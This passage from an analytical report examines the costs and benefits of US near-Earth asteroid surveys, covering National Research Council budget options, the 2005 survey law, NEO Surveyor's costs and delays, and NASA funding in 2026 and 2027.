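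We can allow for this by using a different success rate for each kind of impact. Suppose deflection works 80% of the time for asteroids too small to have global effects, and 5% of the time for larger ones. Over twenty years, the 50 cm infrared telescope removes $1.4 billion of expected loss from smaller impacts, and 80% of that is $1.1 billion. The average system in the 2017 study removes about $12 billion in total over the same period. That leaves about $10.7 billion for global effects, and 5% of that is $0.5 billion. The telescope's benefit is therefore about $1.7 billion, roughly twice its estimated cost of $766 million, ignoring discounting and the cost of operating it for a second decade. The return is respectable but far below the one in the published table.

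### Estimates of how much to spend

The National Research Council considered the budget directly in 2010. Because it found no generally acceptable definition of the best approach, it described what the United States could do with three different amounts of money:

| Yearly budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Existing surveys ($4 million), radar observations ($4 million) and research ($2 million) |
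| $50 million | The same, plus support for a large ground telescope to find 90% of objects above 140 m by 2030 |
| $250 million | The same research, a survey using several telescopes, and a space mission to test deflection |

At the time, NASA was spending about $4 million a year, not counting the Arecibo telescope. The Council concluded that even $10 million a year would never be enough to complete the search for 140 m objects. The $50 million annual budget would be needed for only about four years, and the $250 million one for less than ten. The Council had obtained independent cost estimates for the options, but did not use them in its conclusions because most of the technology was too early in development. Its three budgets are therefore illustrations, and it did not calculate whether the extra benefit of each was worth the extra money.

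The Council thought a ground telescope would probably be enough to meet the goal by 2030, but in 2017 Stokes and colleagues concluded that it would take a telescope in space.

Setting a spending limit requires a value for each life saved. Boslough estimates that undiscovered asteroids cause an average of about 100 deaths a year. At the $2.08 million per life used in the 2017 study, preventing all of them would be worth $208 million a year, excluding property damage. At the US value of $10.4 million, it would be worth about $1 billion. The limit also depends on what else the money could do. Boslough gives the example of rescuers in the Mediterranean who saved migrants for about $1,000 each. If more rescues were available at that price, spending more than $100,000 a year on asteroids would save fewer lives than spending the same money on rescues, though Boslough does not propose that figure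 as a limit.

A government also has to decide when to stop a survey. The 1 m infrared telescope removes 90% of the risk from smaller impacts after ten years and 94% after twenty. The total risk from such impacts is about 50 deaths a year, so the second decade removes the risk of two more deaths a year, a benefit worth about $8 million a year with property included. Running the telescope for that decade costs about $280 million, which would take more than 30 years to recover at that rate. The case for continuing would have to rest on any large asteroids it found, or on its value for short-term warnings.

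### The goals of 1998 and 2005

In 1998 NASA adopted the Spaceguard goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects larger than 1 km by the end of 2008. Astronomers reached it in 2011, three years late, according to Stokes and colleagues. The goal was cheap by the standards of space programmes because a few existing ground telescopes could detect asteroids of this size. It also covered the asteroids that accounted for most of the expected deaths from impacts.

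In 2005 Congress passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects larger than 140 m by 2020. Stokes and colleagues describe the 2003 study as the basis for Congress's instructions, and the size and percentage in the law match the study's recommendation. The study also recommended defining the goal by the amount of risk removed, but the law defined it by the number of objects found. This gives equal credit for finding a 150 m asteroid and a 900 m one, though the larger one would do far more damage.

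NASA missed the 2020 deadline mainly because it did not have enough money. Funding of $4 million a year would have totaled $60 million over the 15 years from 2005, about a quarter of the cost of the cheapest system in the 2003 study. The National Research Council warned in 2010 that spending was too low to meet the goal. By 2017, surveys had found only about 25% of the potentially hazardous asteroids larger than 140 m. Stokes and colleagues wrote that resources, and generally not technology, were limiting the search.

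The 2003 study was also too optimistic. If no ground telescope can reach 90% in under 25 years, a modest increase in funding for ground surveys would not have met the deadline either. To meet it, NASA would have had to start building a space telescope soon after the law passed.

### NEO Surveyor's cost and delays

In December 2022, two years after the deadline, NASA committed to a cost and a launch date for such a telescope, NEO Surveyor. *NASA* (2026), a yearly review of the agency's largest projects by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the total cost as $1,595 million and the launch date as June 2028. Neither had changed by July 2026. The 2027 launch mentioned earlier is a more ambitious plan, and the committed date allows extra time for problems. The mission is due to last five years, so if it launched in June 2028 it would end in 2033, 13 years after the legal deadline.

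The project has already used some of its spare time and money. GAO reports that faults in the detector system led to extra tests, a replacement detector and changes to the cables. A new chamber for testing the telescope in cold, airless conditions needed more cleaning, and parts of it then failed to cool as expected. If these problems continue, the instrument may arrive late. The project also moved $35 million from its 2026 budget to 2025 because its reserves were too small, and it expected them to remain low in 2026 and 2027.

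GAO also reports that the project recently found it might need three observations to track each object's orbit, instead of the two it had planned. The extra observations would leave less time to search for other objects, unless engineers find another solution. NASA (2026) reports that by late October 2026 the sunshade was ready and development was continuing.

NEO Surveyor's telescope is about 50 cm across and will work at L1, so its closest match in the 2017 study is the 50 cm infrared telescope. The study estimated that telescope's cost at $766 million, including ten years of operation. NEO Surveyor will cost about twice as much for five years, although part of the difference is inflation. Using the study's benefits and NEO Surveyor's cost, the five-year benefit-cost ratio drops from 3.3 to 1.6, and the break-even point moves from the second year to the fourth.

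With the mixed success rates used above, the benefit over twenty years was about $1.7 billion, only slightly more than NEO Surveyor's cost. The 2017 study's simulated death tolls suggest that it may also have overestimated the loss from undiscovered asteroids by a factor of more than two. NEO Surveyor is therefore clearly worth its cost if governments could deflect most large asteroids, but may not be if they could deflect only small ones. Valuing lives at the US figure instead of the world average would make the case for the mission much stronger.

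### Funding in late 2026

NEO Surveyor has done well in recent budgets. For the 2026 financial year, the White House requested $266.3 million for it and Congress provided $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The same request would have cancelled two missions to Venus and, by GAO's count, ended 19 of NASA's 36 major projects.

NASA's 2027 budget is not settled. In April the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by 23% and its science budget by 46% (Dreier 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). A committee of the House of Representatives rejected the deepest cuts and set aside at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor (*House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*), about 5% less than in 2026. On 12 November a Senate subcommittee recommended $24.9 billion for NASA as a whole (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee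 Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). Unlike the House version, the Senate proposal includes a modest increase for NASA science (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

Congress has not yet agreed on a budget, so the government is running on a temporary funding law that expires on 11 December. Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026) describes its passage in September. A late or reduced budget would be a particular problem for NEO Surveyor, which has little money in reserve and is still testing its instrument.

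### Where the analysis changed a budget

The studies most clearly influenced the choice of goal. Congress wrote the 2003 team's 140 m threshold into law in 2005, and GAO lists that law as the source of NEO Surveyor's requirements. The studies therefore helped secure $1.6 billion, but only through that law, and 19 years after the 2003 report. The type of telescope also matches the 2017 study, which found infrared telescopes more effective than visible-light ones of the same size and recommended L1 as a location. This match is weaker evidence of influence, because NEO Surveyor continues an earlier project called NEO Camera.

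The benefit-cost ratios seem to have had little effect on NASA's decision. If NASA had chosen the highest ratio, it would have built a 2 m telescope on the ground for about $80 million. It bought a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, because the law requires a certain completeness, which the cheaper telescope could not achieve. A space telescope also had the higher net benefit on the 2017 study's figures. But at NEO Surveyor's actual price, its net benefit after five years is about $0.9 billion, compared with $1.4 billion for the ground telescope.

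The estimates of expected loss did not determine the amount or timing of NASA's yearly spending. The 2003 study estimated the risk at 300 deaths a year, yet in 2010 NASA was spending $4 million a year on the search. By 2017 the estimate had fallen to 180, and spending then rose. In 2026 NEO Surveyor alone received more than the largest yearly budget the National Research Council had considered, before adjusting for inflation.

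Radar funding was much less protected. The Council's smallest budget included $2.5 million a year for asteroid observations at Arecibo, and the Council warned that the observatory would need about $10 million more if other funding for its upkeep ended. The telescope collapsed ten years later.
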